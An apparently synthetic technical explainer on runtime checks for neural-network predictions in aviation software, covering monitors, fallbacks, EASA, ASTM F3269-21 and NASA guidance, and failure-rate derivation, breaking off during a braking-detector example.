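# Runtime checks on neural-network predictions in safety-critical aviation software: writing the requirements and judging whether they work

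## Why a neural network's outputs are checked in flight

Runtime checking means testing each output of a program while the program is in use, and replacing any that fail with something safer. Aviation engineers propose it for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Researchers have studied such networks for estimating a helicopter's weight at takeoff, steering an aircraft along the runway centreline after touchdown, and avoiding collisions. Other software acts on the networks' predictions, so a wrong one can contribute to an accident. A *monitor* is software that decides whether the aircraft may use each prediction. A *fallback* is the trusted source or action that replaces a rejected prediction.

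### What a frozen network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer multiplies its inputs $x$ by stored constants $W$, called weights, adds further constants $b$, and passes the sums through a simple function. This function commonly replaces negative values with zero, so the layer passes $h = \max(0, Wx + b)$ to the next one. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples as closely as the training algorithm can make them. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) separates this learning phase from the inference phase, in which the network computes outputs but its weights no longer change. A *learned component* is a network whose weights are fixed before flight, together with the code that runs it. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports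 that the first version of ED-324/ARP6983, a planned standard for machine learning in aircraft, will cover only frozen models.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight, which no onboard sensor measures. The network takes 25 readings, half a second apart, of each of 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. Its internal memory is reset to zero before every prediction, so the same 350 numbers always produce the same weight.

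This repeatability lets testers reproduce any error they find, but it doesn't make the network more accurate. A network that gets an input wrong gets it wrong every time, and a second computer running an identical copy on the same input will produce the same wrong output.

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, trace a neural network's errors to three sources. The network may be unable to represent the true function, the training examples are only a sample of the possible inputs, and the training algorithm may not find the best weights. More data reduces the second problem but does not remove it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the data as the specification of a learned component, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Developers rely on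 smoothness to cover the gaps, meaning that an input between two examples should get an output between theirs. Smoothness is hard to ensure with some learning algorithms.

A neural network's errors can grow quickly on *out-of-distribution inputs*, which are inputs unlike its training data. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports the errors of networks that estimate an aircraft's sideways offset and heading from images of a runway. A network trained only on afternoon images, for which night images are out-of-distribution, had a combined squared error of 3.3 on new afternoon images and 68.9 on night images. Training on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images together reduced the night error to 15.7, still four to six times the same network's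 daytime errors. All the images came from one simulated runway, so these results illustrate the effect but don't predict its size in service.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not settle the matter

Developers of airborne software work to a standard called DO-178C. The software's *design assurance level* determines which of the standard's objectives apply and how independently someone must check the work. The levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Developers write requirements, write code that implements them and derive tests from them. They keep records that let a reviewer trace code to its requirement and test. Then they measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. Code that no test exercised points to a missing test, a missing requirement or an unintended function.

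Dmitriev and colleagues describe two problems that learned weights cause for conventional software assurance. First, nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement, because training sets all the weights together and their values mean nothing to a human reader. Second, code coverage is much less informative, because a network's code is a plain sequence of multiplications and additions. They cite a case in which one randomly picked input exercised all of the code. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which coverage does not measure. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, likewise find that DO-178C has no clear approach to components that developers build and qualify with data.

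Dmitriev and colleagues argue that a learned component can still meet all the DO-178C objectives that apply at level D. They place the network at the layer of low-level requirements, for which the standard sets no objectives at that level. Above level D, engineers disagree about how to classify the network's weights. DO-178C recognises *parameter data items*, files that change what software does without changing its executable code. Dmitriev and colleagues rule out this category for weights because developers would have to verify all the behaviour that the file produces. Valot and colleagues use it anyway, for a component that they assume to be at level C. They base their verification instead on two requirements: the deployed network must reproduce the trained one bit for bit, and its mean error on data kept out of training must stay below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight.

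They chose a statistical requirement because no formula links the flight parameters to the weight, so nobody can write down the expected output for a given input. But a limit on the mean error still allows a large error on a single takeoff. Ninety-nine predictions with an error of 2% and one with an error of 40% average 2.4% and meet that threshold. Valot and colleagues also require the mean error in testing to closely match the mean error for all inputs in the design conditions, but this doesn't limit individual errors either.

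Developers try to make the system safe through the software around the network. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway-detection system in which conventional software layers bound and monitor the network's output. These layers go through the traditional certification process. This is a form of *run-time assurance*, in which a trusted monitor and a trusted fallback limit the behaviour of a less trusted function.

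In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) find compelling evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation, but they doubt that its usual benefits extend to neural networks. With conventional software, a level A monitor can allow the complex function it monitors to drop to level C. To do the same with a neural network, developers would have to show that the network reaches level C, that the monitor detects every one of the network's failure conditions under all operating conditions, and that no network failure can disable the monitor. Partitioning the software can in principle meet the third condition, but Fenn and colleagues think it unclear whether anyone can show the first two.

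### The path of one prediction

In an invented example, a network predicts how much runway an aircraft will need to stop, based on its weight and approach speed, the wind, the temperature and the runway's surface condition. A fully checked prediction passes through six stages.

1. An input check tests the incoming values. It is a *plausibility check*, which compares a value with limits, physical laws, earlier values or an independent source. A negative weight fails, and so does a wind reading that contradicts a second sensor.
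2. The network computes the landing distance.
3. An output check applies the same kind of test to the answer, and rejects for instance a distance shorter than full braking could achieve. Beside it works the *error flag*, a signal from the learned component, or from a calculation on its internal values, that its own prediction does not deserve trust.
4. A timer raises a *latency alarm* if the prediction takes longer than a set time.
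5. A switch reads the results of the checks and passes on either the network's answer or a substitute.
6. The fallback supplies the substitute, here by reading it from a *certified lookup table*, a table of precomputed answers that forms part of the aircraft's approved software or data.

Published designs differ in which of these they include. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) puts two input checks before a network that finds the runway in camera images, and a check on the network's internal values after it. Paul and colleagues (2026) place an input filter before each of three networks, one per camera, and leave the downstream flight management system to compare the three outputs. Terms also vary. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), the automotive standard ISO 26262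 lists range checks and plausibility checks as separate mechanisms, whereas the single term used above covers both.

One design, the *Safety Net*, combines a network with a lookup table that holds the correct answer for every input on which the network is known to be wrong, so it doesn't need to judge the prediction. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) applies this design to collision avoidance, where developers can divide the inputs into a finite grid, test the network at every point, and use the table to correct the remaining errors.

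### What can go wrong, and which check can see it

Five kinds of failure reach these checks. The table has no column for the fallback because it doesn't detect failures; it is used only after another mechanism flags a problem.

| Failure | Input check | Output check | Error flag | Latency alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output on a valid input | No, unless it also tests for unfamiliar inputs | Only if the output is implausible | Sometimes | No |
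| Input outside the design conditions | Yes, where sensors measure the condition | Only if the output is implausible | Sometimes | No |
| Faulty sensor data | Yes, if the value is implausible or contradicts another source | Only if the output is implausible | Only if the data disturb the network | No |
| Hardware fault in the network's computer | No | Only if the output is implausible | Sometimes, but the fault may corrupt the flag too | Only if the fault slows or stops the computation |
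| Late or missing output | No | No, there is nothing to test yet | No | Yes |

Fenn and colleagues observe that engineers detect the loss of a function more readily than one that keeps producing wrong values, and they expect the same to be true of systems with neural networks. Hardware faults can cause either a missing output or a corrupted one. A monitor on the same faulty processor may fail along with the network, which is why monitors are required to be independent of the network.

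Sensor faults are harder to detect when the false value looks reasonable. If the hypothetical landing-distance network receives a weight that is a few tonnes too low but within limits, it may compute the correct distance for that weight, which is too short for the actual aircraft. The network is working properly, so there is little to trigger an error flag. Only a second source for the weight, or an independent estimate of the distance, would expose the mistake.

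The *operational design domain* is the stated set of operating conditions for which developers design the learned component, for example a range of positions on the approach, clear daylight and no fog. A check on this domain is limited by the measurements it uses. Dario and colleagues defined the domain of their runway detector by both geometry and weather, but their data included measurements only of geometry, so their check tested only position and attitude. It could not detect the artificial fog they later added to the images, because the fog did not change the aircraft's recorded position.

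The operational design domain also does not coincide with the training data. Of the 12,212 training images in the public set that Dario and colleagues used, only 7,868, about 64%, lay inside the approach geometry they had specified, and they discarded the rest. The dangerous mismatch is the opposite one, in which an input satisfies every stated condition but resembles nothing in the training set. Tests for out-of-distribution inputs are meant to catch such cases, but they can miss some. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only the features its training task required. A detector that works from the network's internal values can therefore fail to flag a new object that differs in some other feature. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) acknowledges that monitoring in operation may miss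 some novel inputs inside the domain, and turns to output checks and failover instead.

A network can also give a wrong answer to an input that is valid and familiar. Dario and colleagues call this an in-distribution error and note that its cause is rarely understandable. Input checks don't catch it because they are designed to accept such inputs. An error flag may catch it if the network's internal values differ from those that accompany correct predictions. An output check catches it if the answer breaks a known limit or changes faster than is physically possible. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) gives an example from road traffic, the feasible rate of change of a pedestrian's position. A landing distance that is slightly too short would pass such a check. Paul and colleagues (in the 2026 study) conclude that no requirement on the component can control errors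 of this kind, and that downstream software may have to detect them. Their three-camera comparison detects them when the networks' answers diverge, but it would miss an error that all three networks share.

### What a safety support requirement is

A *safety support requirement* requires the software around a neural network to check the network's predictions in operation and handle wrong, missing or late ones safely. The phrase is a working label that no standard defines. The nearest established term is *derived requirement*, which DO-178C uses for requirements that arise during design and do not trace directly to a higher-level one. DO-178C also requires developers to report derived requirements to the people who carry out the system safety assessment.

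Valot and colleagues write a derived requirement that the component output a validity signal, which is true when the inputs lie inside the operational design domain and false otherwise. They also require the network to compute its answer in under 1 millisecond. Because the validity signal depends only on the inputs, it would still be true for a bad estimate from inputs inside the domain. Paul and colleagues (2026) write a "downstream requirement" that the flight management system announce a failure when all three lateral corrections disagree for 10 consecutive cycles. This gives a tester a condition, a duration and a response to measure, but it doesn't specify how large a difference counts as disagreement.

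*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets requirements for a run-time assurance layer on a neural controller that flies a wingman aircraft. The layer must correct any command that would break safe separation or take the aircraft out of its approved airspace, and its own manoeuvres must stay within the aircraft's structural and flight limits. If the layer fails, it must inform the human pilot and hand over control. It must also act only when necessary. A monitor can err by accepting a wrong prediction (a *missed detection*) or by rejecting a correct one (a *false alarm*). A monitor that rejected everything would never miss an error, but the aircraft would always fly on its fallback.

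## What the aviation rules and standards ask for

The binding rules for aircraft set the level of safety and leave most of the method to the *applicant*, the organisation that asks an authority to approve a design. The more detailed texts on checking a neural network in operation are non-binding guidance papers, proposals, voluntary standards and research recommendations. A requirement writer still has to take them into account, because an authority can apply them to a particular project.

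### The European rules in preparation

The existing principle of safety assessment, as summarized by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), is that the more severe the effect of a failure, the less likely the failure must be. The same principle applies to aircraft with neural networks, and EASA adds that machine learning should bring no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. An applicant may well need a monitor to reach that level of safety, but the principle doesn't specify which outputs to test or the minimum share of errors to catch.

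EASA is drafting more specific rules. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its obligations apply in phases, and it amends the regulation that governs EASA's own work. EASA (2026) describes the agency's response in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The consultation was to run for three months, according to *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, from the trade site Avionics and Testing Innovations. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the regulations for each part of aviation.

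The proposal is not binding, but the terms of reference for this rulemaking, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 of the agency's concept paper as the basis of the work. Applicants who write requirements against Issue 02 today are therefore using the text from which the future rules will be developed.

### EASA's runtime objectives

EASA published Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, in March 2024. EASA presents it as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance, and does not promise approval to applicants who follow it. The paper can be applied to a project through a Certification Review Item, a document in which EASA and the applicant agree how to handle a particular certification question.

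The levels in the title describe the division of work between people and machine. At Level 1 the system informs or advises a person, and at Level 2 it also decides or acts under human oversight. The invented landing-distance network from the previous section would be Level 1A if it only showed the pilots a distance. If it also set the brakes automatically, and the pilots could override it, it would be Level 2A.

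EASA will at first accept only applications in which the part containing the trained model has no items at design assurance level A or B, and this limit applies to every design with a monitor. Applicants also should not reduce the assurance level of any item within that part. EASA intends to revisit both limits once it has more experience with machine learning.

Six numbered objectives deal with monitoring and recording:

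- **EXP-04.** The system can indicate how much confidence the network's output deserves, based on measurements or on a quantified uncertainty.
- **EXP-05.** It can monitor whether its inputs lie within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution.
- **EXP-06.** It can monitor whether its outputs lie within the specified performance boundaries.
- **EXP-07.** It can monitor whether the confidence from EXP-04 meets the specified level.
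- **EXP-08.** The results of the three monitors above go into the recorded data.
- **EXP-09.** The applicant provides the means to record and retrieve the data that investigators need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.

The words "range and distribution" in EXP-05 call for two different tests. A range test checks each value separately. In the invented example, a heavy aircraft, a strong tailwind and a wet runway may each be within limits, while the training data contain hardly any landings that combine all three. Only a distribution test could detect this. This matters because a developer can guarantee a network's performance on unseen data only if those data follow the distribution identified during development, as Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) explain in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean.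 The report is not binding, but it shows what EXP-05 is for.

EXP-06 takes more interpretation because a network's performance normally means its accuracy, which software cannot measure in flight without knowing the right answer. If the landing-distance network predicts too short a distance, the software has no true figure to compare it with. The requirement writer therefore has to replace "performance boundaries" with limits that a plausibility check can test.

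A bigger gap in EXP-05 to EXP-07 is that they require detection but no reaction. As worded, they would allow a system to detect and record a bad prediction and still use it. Two other objectives, on what EASA calls *safety risk mitigation*, cover the reaction. Under SRM-01, the applicant judges whether the evidence from development is good enough or whether the remaining risk calls for an extra layer of protection. The more critical the function and the higher its AI level, the more likely it is to need one. If it does, the applicant provides that layer under SRM-02. EASA's main example is to monitor the output, take the network out of use when the output is bad, and recover through a traditional backup system. Another option is to let the user switch the function off.

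EASA uses "safety net" as a general term for such a backup. The table-based Safety Net design is one example, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* maps it to EASA's objectives.

EASA allows the extra layer to compensate for gaps in *learning assurance* (the evidence that developers prepared the data and trained the network properly) and in explainability, but not for an incomplete safety assessment or missing work on information security. The layer also becomes part of the safety assessment, which may require it to be independent of the network.

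### What the recorder has to keep

EASA lists "anticipated means of compliance" for EXP-09, which are ways it expects applicants to show that they meet the objective. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue while the system operates. The data should show each deviation from expected behaviour, with its time and, where applicable, its severity. They should also let an analyst reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it.

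Operators use these data for routine safety monitoring, and applicants use them for continuous safety assessment, for example to check whether inputs in service are drifting from the original assumptions. Accident investigators also need the data, so an airborne system should store them in crashworthy memory that keeps its contents for long periods without power. The network's computer does not have to record the data itself, and EASA often prefers a dedicated recorder.

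A requirement for the invented network could follow almost directly from this. The recorder would have to keep every set of inputs, the predicted distance, the result of each check and the source finally used. If it kept only the distance the pilots saw, nobody could later count the false alarms, because the rejected predictions would be gone.

The monitoring objectives, EXP-04 to EXP-09, also apply when an applicant reuses an approved network. EASA considers four kinds of change: a new installation, a new application, a new development environment and a new computer to run the network. For several of these, the applicant can take credit for much of the earlier work on data and training, but the monitoring objectives apply to all four. An applicant who moved the landing-distance network to a different processor would therefore have to check again whether its monitors work, even if the weights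 stayed the same.

### Proposed Issue 03

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and asked for comments by 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. It also explores Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. If nobody is present, the system cannot fall back on handing a rejected prediction to a pilot.

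The objective numbers above are from Issue 02. Specifications that cite them should name the issue, because a later one could renumber or reword the objectives. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for achieving the objectives attached to EASA's newer concepts, such as the operational design domain.

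### The FAA and the joint industry standard

The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles for the agency's own work and distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to change. It contains no runtime objectives comparable to EXP-05 or SRM-02, so an applicant cannot show compliance with it in the same way.

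SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft through their committees G-34 and WG-114. The planned standard, ED-324/ARP6983, will at first cover only frozen models. In March 2024, EASA described it as still in progress and planned to use it to complete its own means of compliance. Any project that wants to cite the standard should first confirm with SAE or EUROCAE which edition, if any, they have issued.

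### ASTM F3269-21, part by part

The most concrete requirements come from ASTM International, another standards body. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) describes a run-time assurance architecture for drones, parts of which may also suit crewed aircraft. The monitored function, called the *complex function*, can be any function that has not gone through accepted design assurance, including a neural network. Designers comply by deriving their own requirements from the standard, putting them into the specification of the larger system, and verifying them there. The standard uses "shall" for mandatory requirements and "should" for recommendations.

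The architecture rests on two limits, one inside the other. The outer limit, the *predefined bounds*, encloses the conditions in which the aircraft is safe, and if the system leaves them, run-time assurance has failed. The inner limit is the *trigger threshold*. When the system crosses it, the monitor switches to a *recovery function*, the standard's term for a fallback. The space between the limits gives the fallback room to work. Requirements RTAS-007 and RTAS-008 oblige the designer to define both. (The full identifiers begin with "F3269-".)

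This approach suits flight control because sensors can measure height above the ground or distance from another aircraft. It is harder to apply to a network that supplies information. For the invented landing-distance network, the unsafe condition might be a displayed distance shorter than the aircraft needs. The software cannot observe that condition directly, so the designer would have to set the trigger threshold on another quantity, such as the gap between the prediction and a conservative estimate.

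The **input manager** makes data fit for the other trusted parts to use. Under IM-002 it "conditions" all untrusted data by dropping invalid values, limiting them to a permitted range or marking them as out of range. Under IM-003 it performs "dynamic consistency checking" on all data, and under IM-006 it reports the quality of the data it passes on, such as accuracy and latency. If the monitor checks the network's output directly, that output also goes through the input manager first.

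IM-003 is ambiguous. The standard defines dynamic consistency as comparing independently measured variables using known models of behaviour, but one of its examples is a range check that a compass heading lies between 0 and 360 degrees, which needs no second measurement. A designer could claim to meet IM-003 with either kind of check. For the landing-distance network, only the comparison would help against an incorrect but plausible aircraft weight, so the derived requirement should state that comparison explicitly.

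**Safety monitor.** SM-003 allows the monitor to watch the network's output, the output of the switch, the behaviour of the larger system, or any combination of these. SM-004 requires it to detect behaviours which indicate that the larger system will leave its safe state, so a wrong answer that does not affect safety need not trigger a response. SM-005 requires the monitor to select and activate a suitable fallback when the system crosses the threshold. SM-007 requires a priority scheme when there are several fallbacks, and SM-008 requires an arbitrator to settle conflicting recommendations when there are several monitors.

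**Switch.** The switch shall accept a selection only from the safety monitor (RS-001), pass on only the selected source (RS-002), and have exactly one source at all times (RS-003). If the design also follows EASA's suggestion of letting the user switch the function off, RS-001 means that the pilot's command would have to go through the monitor or act somewhere outside the switch.

**Recovery function.** The fallback recovery function shall accept only trusted data from the input manager (RF-001), have an output ready when the monitor selects it (RF-002), and keep the result within the predefined bounds (RF-005). It should also signal the monitor when it cannot provide an output (RF-003). A person can be the recovery function, so a pilot who calculates the landing distance by hand could in principle count as one.

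Some requirements apply to the whole arrangement. Designers shall detect and handle failures of the trusted parts themselves (RTAS-009) and quantify the effect of delays, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery (RTAS-003), for which an appendix gives an example. They shall also work out where the protection holds. If $D_{RF_i}$ is the set of operating points at which evidence from development shows that fallback $i$ works, and $D_{M_j}$ the set at which such evidence shows that monitor $j$ detects misbehaviour, the protected region is

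$$D_{RTA} = \left(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\right) \cap \left(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\right).$$

RTAS-006 then allows use of the system only inside this region. Suppose the invented network's monitor works for dry and wet runways, but the fallback table holds only dry-runway distances. Wet runways are outside the region, however good the monitor is. The formula counts a point as protected if any monitor and any fallback cover it, so it also relies on the monitor selecting a fallback that works there.

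For neural networks, $D_M$ is the hard part. An output check that catches only implausible distances does not detect all misbehaviour at any operating point where the network might give a plausible but wrong distance. Designers can make the protected region look larger on paper by narrowing the definition of misbehaviour to what the check can detect, so a reviewer should read that definition before accepting the region.

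F3269-21 recommends, as best practice, that the designer choose a threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate and state that rate in the larger system's specification. The standard gives no figure for an acceptable rate, and its numbered requirements set no maximum rate of missed detections.

The next table matches the stages of a checked prediction to the two sets of requirements.

| Stage | EASA Issue 02 | ASTM F3269-21 |
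|---|---|---|
| Input check | EXP-05 | IM-002, IM-003 |
| Output check | EXP-06 | SM-003, SM-004 |
| Error flag | EXP-04, EXP-07 | No specific requirement |
| Latency alarm | None among EXP-04 to EXP-09 | RTAS-003, on timing in general |
| Switch | SRM-02, if SRM-01 finds a need | RS-001 to RS-003 |
| Fallback | SRM-02, if SRM-01 finds a need | RF-001 to RF-005 |
| Recording | EXP-08, EXP-09 | No specific requirement |

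A project that used only the EASA monitoring objectives would not be prompted to set a time limit, and one that used only the ASTM requirements would not be prompted to keep the data.

### NASA's recommendations and the credit a monitor earns

In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, Brat and Pai (2023) offer preliminary NASA recommendations meant to inform the FAA and the standards bodies. They start from the premise that a run-time assurance scheme must itself be trustworthy, meaning that it is fit for its intended purpose and introduces no hazards of its own. They want the scheme to be simpler than the function it monitors, since otherwise the monitor would be as hard to verify as the network.

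A monitor can itself add hazards. In the invented example, a fault in the monitor could blank the landing distance during the approach, or a false alarm could replace a correct distance with a much longer one and lead the crew to divert unnecessarily. Brat and Pai recommend that developers identify the monitor's own contributions to hazards, mitigate them, and feed them back into the system safety analysis. Conditions that make the watched function fail must not disable the monitor or the fallback. Developers should also verify that the fallback is correct and safe from any state the system could be in when the monitor switches to it. Having an output available is not enough to meet this requirement, because a lookup table may always return a distance, but a longer distance is of little use once the aircraft has touched down.

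Brat and Pai compared their recommendations with ASTM F3269-21 and found them mostly in agreement. They differ mainly on how much other evidence a monitor can replace. The standard offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions whose developers may be unable to produce the conventional evidence. It also lets developers improve the function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. Brat and Pai do not accept that a monitor relieves developers of their responsibilities for the function itself, because safety has to hold for the integrated system, and assuring the function further protects against hazardous interactions between the system's parts.

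The ASTM standard is partly in line with NASA's stricter view, since it advises against using run-time assurance to make up for poor design. EASA's position is also closer to NASA's, because its extra layer covers only what learning assurance and explainability do not. The stricter view seems better for neural networks, because Fenn and colleagues, including Pai, doubt that a monitor can be proved complete. An applicant in Europe should in any case plan to supply both the monitor and the evidence from training.

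Brat and Pai ask that run-time assurance "measurably" reduce risk but do not specify by how much. They tie the monitor's required performance to the severity of the hazard and accept that a more critical function may justify more false alarms. The applicant has to turn these criteria into a rate and defend it.

The table gives each document's status from the sources above. The most recent of them, EASA's conference paper, dates from September 2026.

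| Document | Status | What it asks for at runtime | What it leaves to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024; not binding unless a project adopts it | Monitoring of inputs, outputs and confidence; recording; a backup where the remaining risk calls for one | Detection and false-alarm rates, confidence threshold, choice of method |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed 12 August 2026 | Extends the framework to Level 3 and further AI techniques | Deciding which issue to cite in the meantime |
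| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rule, November 2025; not binding | General specifications for trustworthy AI, developed from Issue 02 | Preparing for rules specific to each part of aviation, planned for a second proposal |
| FAA AI safety assurance roadmap | Plan for the agency's own work, 2024; not binding | No specific runtime objectives | Agreeing the means of compliance with the FAA |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | In progress in March 2024; confirm the current edition | First version planned for frozen models only | Everything, until there is an edition to cite |
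| F3269-21 | Published voluntary standard, 2021 | Input manager, safety monitor, switch and recovery function; timing analysis; protected region | Safe bounds, trigger threshold, false-alarm rate, evidence of detection |
| NASA recommendations by Brat and Pai | Preliminary research advice, 2023; not binding | A simple, independent monitor that adds no hazard; a verified fallback; recording | Techniques, detection rate, acceptable false alarms |

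## Deriving the requirements from the hazard assessment

The standards leave the applicant to decide how many wrong outputs a monitor may miss. That number comes from the hazard assessment, in which safety engineers list the ways a function can fail, called failure conditions, and classify the severity of each. For each condition, they take the rate that the rules allow for its severity and divide it between the network and its monitor.

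### Naming and classifying the failure

A *failure condition* is a state, caused by one or more failures, that affects the aircraft or the people in it. Engineers consider at least two for every function, one in which the function stops and one in which it continues but gives wrong results. When a monitor rejects a wrong output, it replaces the second condition with the first, because the aircraft is left without the network's answer.

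Loss of a function and malfunction are easy to confuse. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) reworks the safety assessment of an emergency braking system whose network detects "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the crew. An earlier assessment had treated a missing warning as a loss of the alerting function. Pai classes it as a malfunction, because every part of the system can be running normally when the warning fails to appear. Checking only whether the system is available would therefore miss this failure.

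The severity of the failure condition then determines both the allowed rate and the design assurance level. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a Turin master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, gives these values for large helicopters:

| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed rate per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, multiple deaths | Below $10^{-9}$ | A |
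| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few deaths or severe injuries | Below $10^{-7}$ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, much higher crew workload | Below $10^{-5}$ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly higher workload | Below $10^{-3}$ | D |

Severity depends heavily on how the crew uses the output. Pai keeps the earlier rating of Minor for a missing sign warning, because the pilots look for the signs themselves and the warning is only a backup. Dalla Corte studies a network that advises helicopter pilots on lining up with a runway, and rates misleading advice Major and lost advice Minor. Paul and colleagues (2026) study an aircraft that steers itself along the runway, and rate both wrong steering and lost steering Catastrophic. Their input filter can therefore contribute to a Catastrophic failure even when it works as designed. If it blocks an unfamiliar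 image, the network behind it produces no output, and if all three networks produce none, the aircraft has no steering data.

The invented landing-distance network makes one prediction a second during a 10-minute approach, or 600 predictions. Its failure condition is that it understates the true landing distance by more than 10% and nobody notices. For example, the display shows less than 1,800 metres when the aircraft needs 2,000. The assumed limit on the probability of this failure is $10^{-7}$ per flight hour, the figure for a Hazardous failure.

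The 10% tolerance also needs a justification. Dalla Corte proposes taking the tolerance from a regulation if there is one, otherwise from an equivalent conventional system, and only then from engineering judgement agreed with the authority. For the helicopter network, he starts from the 0.3 nautical miles of navigation accuracy required on approach. He reduces this to 0.2 nautical miles because the position can be wrong in two directions at once, and converts the result to 0.0033 degrees of latitude. For a landing distance, the natural starting point is the safety margin that the operator already adds to the calculated distance. If part of that margin covers a late touchdown, that part cannot also cover the network's error.

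### Giving a network a failure rate

The rates in the table apply to hardware, which wears out and breaks at random. Engineers normally assign software a design assurance level rather than a failure probability.

Pai argues that a frozen network can still have a failure rate, because its inputs arrive at random even though its answers do not. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer to input $x$, $y$ the correct answer and $\Pr(x)$ the probability of meeting that input, then

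$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) = \sum_{x:\, f(x) \neq y} \Pr(x).$$

The error rate therefore depends on where the aircraft flies as well as on the network. If an airline moved its aircraft to routes with wetter runways, the error rate could rise even though the network had not changed.

When a network outputs a number, a prediction counts as wrong if its error exceeds a set threshold. Dalla Corte calls the share of test inputs with an error above the threshold the *exceedance rate*. For a function whose misleading output is Major, he limits this rate to 5%, minus a margin for poorer performance on unseen data. He also divides the operational design domain into groups of conditions, such as night with poor visibility, and allows 7.5% in the groups where the network does worst. If a group exceeds that, the developer has to retrain the network or exclude those conditions. The group limit protects against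 a network that does well on average but badly in some conditions, such as wet runways with a tailwind. For the landing-distance network, the count should include only predicted distances that are too short, since these create the hazard.

These percentages are much looser than the hourly rates. A network wrong on 5% of its inputs would show about 30 wrong landing distances in every approach. From Minor to Catastrophic, Dalla Corte's proposed limit falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%, while the allowed hourly rate for hardware falls a millionfold. He presents the percentages as one constraint to combine with monitors, fallbacks and human oversight, so an applicant cannot use them alone to show that the system meets an hourly limit.

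Dalla Corte also sketches a way to convert a per-input error probability $q$ into an hourly figure, and warns that it depends on strong assumptions. If one wrong output is enough to cause the failure, the probability of at least one wrong output in $N$ is $1-(1-q)^N$. If the failure takes $k$ wrong outputs in a row, he uses $(N/k)\,q^k$. With $q = 5\%$ and the 600 predictions of one approach, at least one wrong output is practically certain, but the probability of ten in a row is about $6 \times 10^{-12}$.

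That tiny number comes almost entirely from assuming that the errors are independent. An aircraft's weight and speed and the wind barely change from one second to the next, so a network that is wrong now will probably still be wrong a second later. The invented example therefore counts a run of consecutive wrong predictions as one error. Its network has an assumed error rate of $p = 10^{-3}$ per flight hour, or one error in 1,000 approaches if every flight lasts an hour.

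### From a safety objective to a network requirement

Pai's braking study shows how to derive a training target from an allowed failure rate. The alerting failure is classified as Minor, so its limit is $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into larger ones, assigns part of that limit to the sign detector. Adjusted for flight length and the number of signs encountered, this share is $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation.

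The detector examines 12 images in the time available to raise a warning. That time depends on the aircraft's taxiing speed and braking, a pilot reaction time of 3 seconds, and a maximum detection distance of 85 metres. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so the system fails when the network misses it in 7 or more. If the network misses the sign in any one image with probability $r$, the probability of failure is

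$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} r^i (1-r)^{12-i}.$$

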